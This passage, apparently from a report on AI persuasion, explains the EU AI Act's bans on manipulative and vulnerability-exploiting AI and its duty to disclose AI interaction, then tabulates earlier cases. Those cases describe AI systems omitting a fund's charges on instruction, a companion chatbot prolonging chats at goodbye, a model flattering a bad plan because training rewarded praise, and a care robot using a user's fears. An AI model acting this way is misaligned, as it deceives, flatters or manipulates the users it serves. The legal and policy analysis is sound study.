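1. It uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
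3. This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to another person or to a group.

The 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote had "likely" instead of "reasonably likely". A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. The Act sets no fixed threshold for significant harm. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

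Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have also had to make sure those people are told they are dealing with an AI. A provider is, roughly, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. People must be told clearly, and no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI, and some systems that the law authorises for detecting crime are exempt.

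Many cases of persuasion by social agents fall outside the Act's bans, and its disclosure duty covers only part of what a user might want to know. The table applies the Act's text to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | The bans | What the disclosure duty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's agent omits the fund's annual charge | Probably outside, unless the loss is large enough to be significant harm; consumer and financial law may still apply | That the bank has told it to sell the fund |
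| A companion chatbot promises one more thing when the user says goodbye | Outside if the user loses a few minutes; less clear if this goes on for months and harms the user's health | That the company may earn more from longer chats |
| A model praises a bad restaurant plan because users rate praise highly | Doubtful, because nobody set out to mislead the user | That training favoured praise |
| A company's agent makes sound arguments for a bypass in 10,000 conversations | Outside, because it uses no manipulative technique | Who is paying, and that the agent argues for only one side |
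| The robot uses Marta's fear of being a burden to get her to physiotherapy | Perhaps an exploited vulnerability, but outside unless significant harm is reasonably likely | That it is using what it knows about her |

EU rules already require political advertisements to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that these rules do not cover AI chatbots, but suggest them as a model for disclosing an agent's aim and instructions. They argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because an operator could describe its aim misleadingly. An auditor could compare the notice the bank gave Nadia with the bank's system prompt. That comparison would not reveal a problem with the model that praised the restaurant plan, because its operator had no persuasive aim to disclose.
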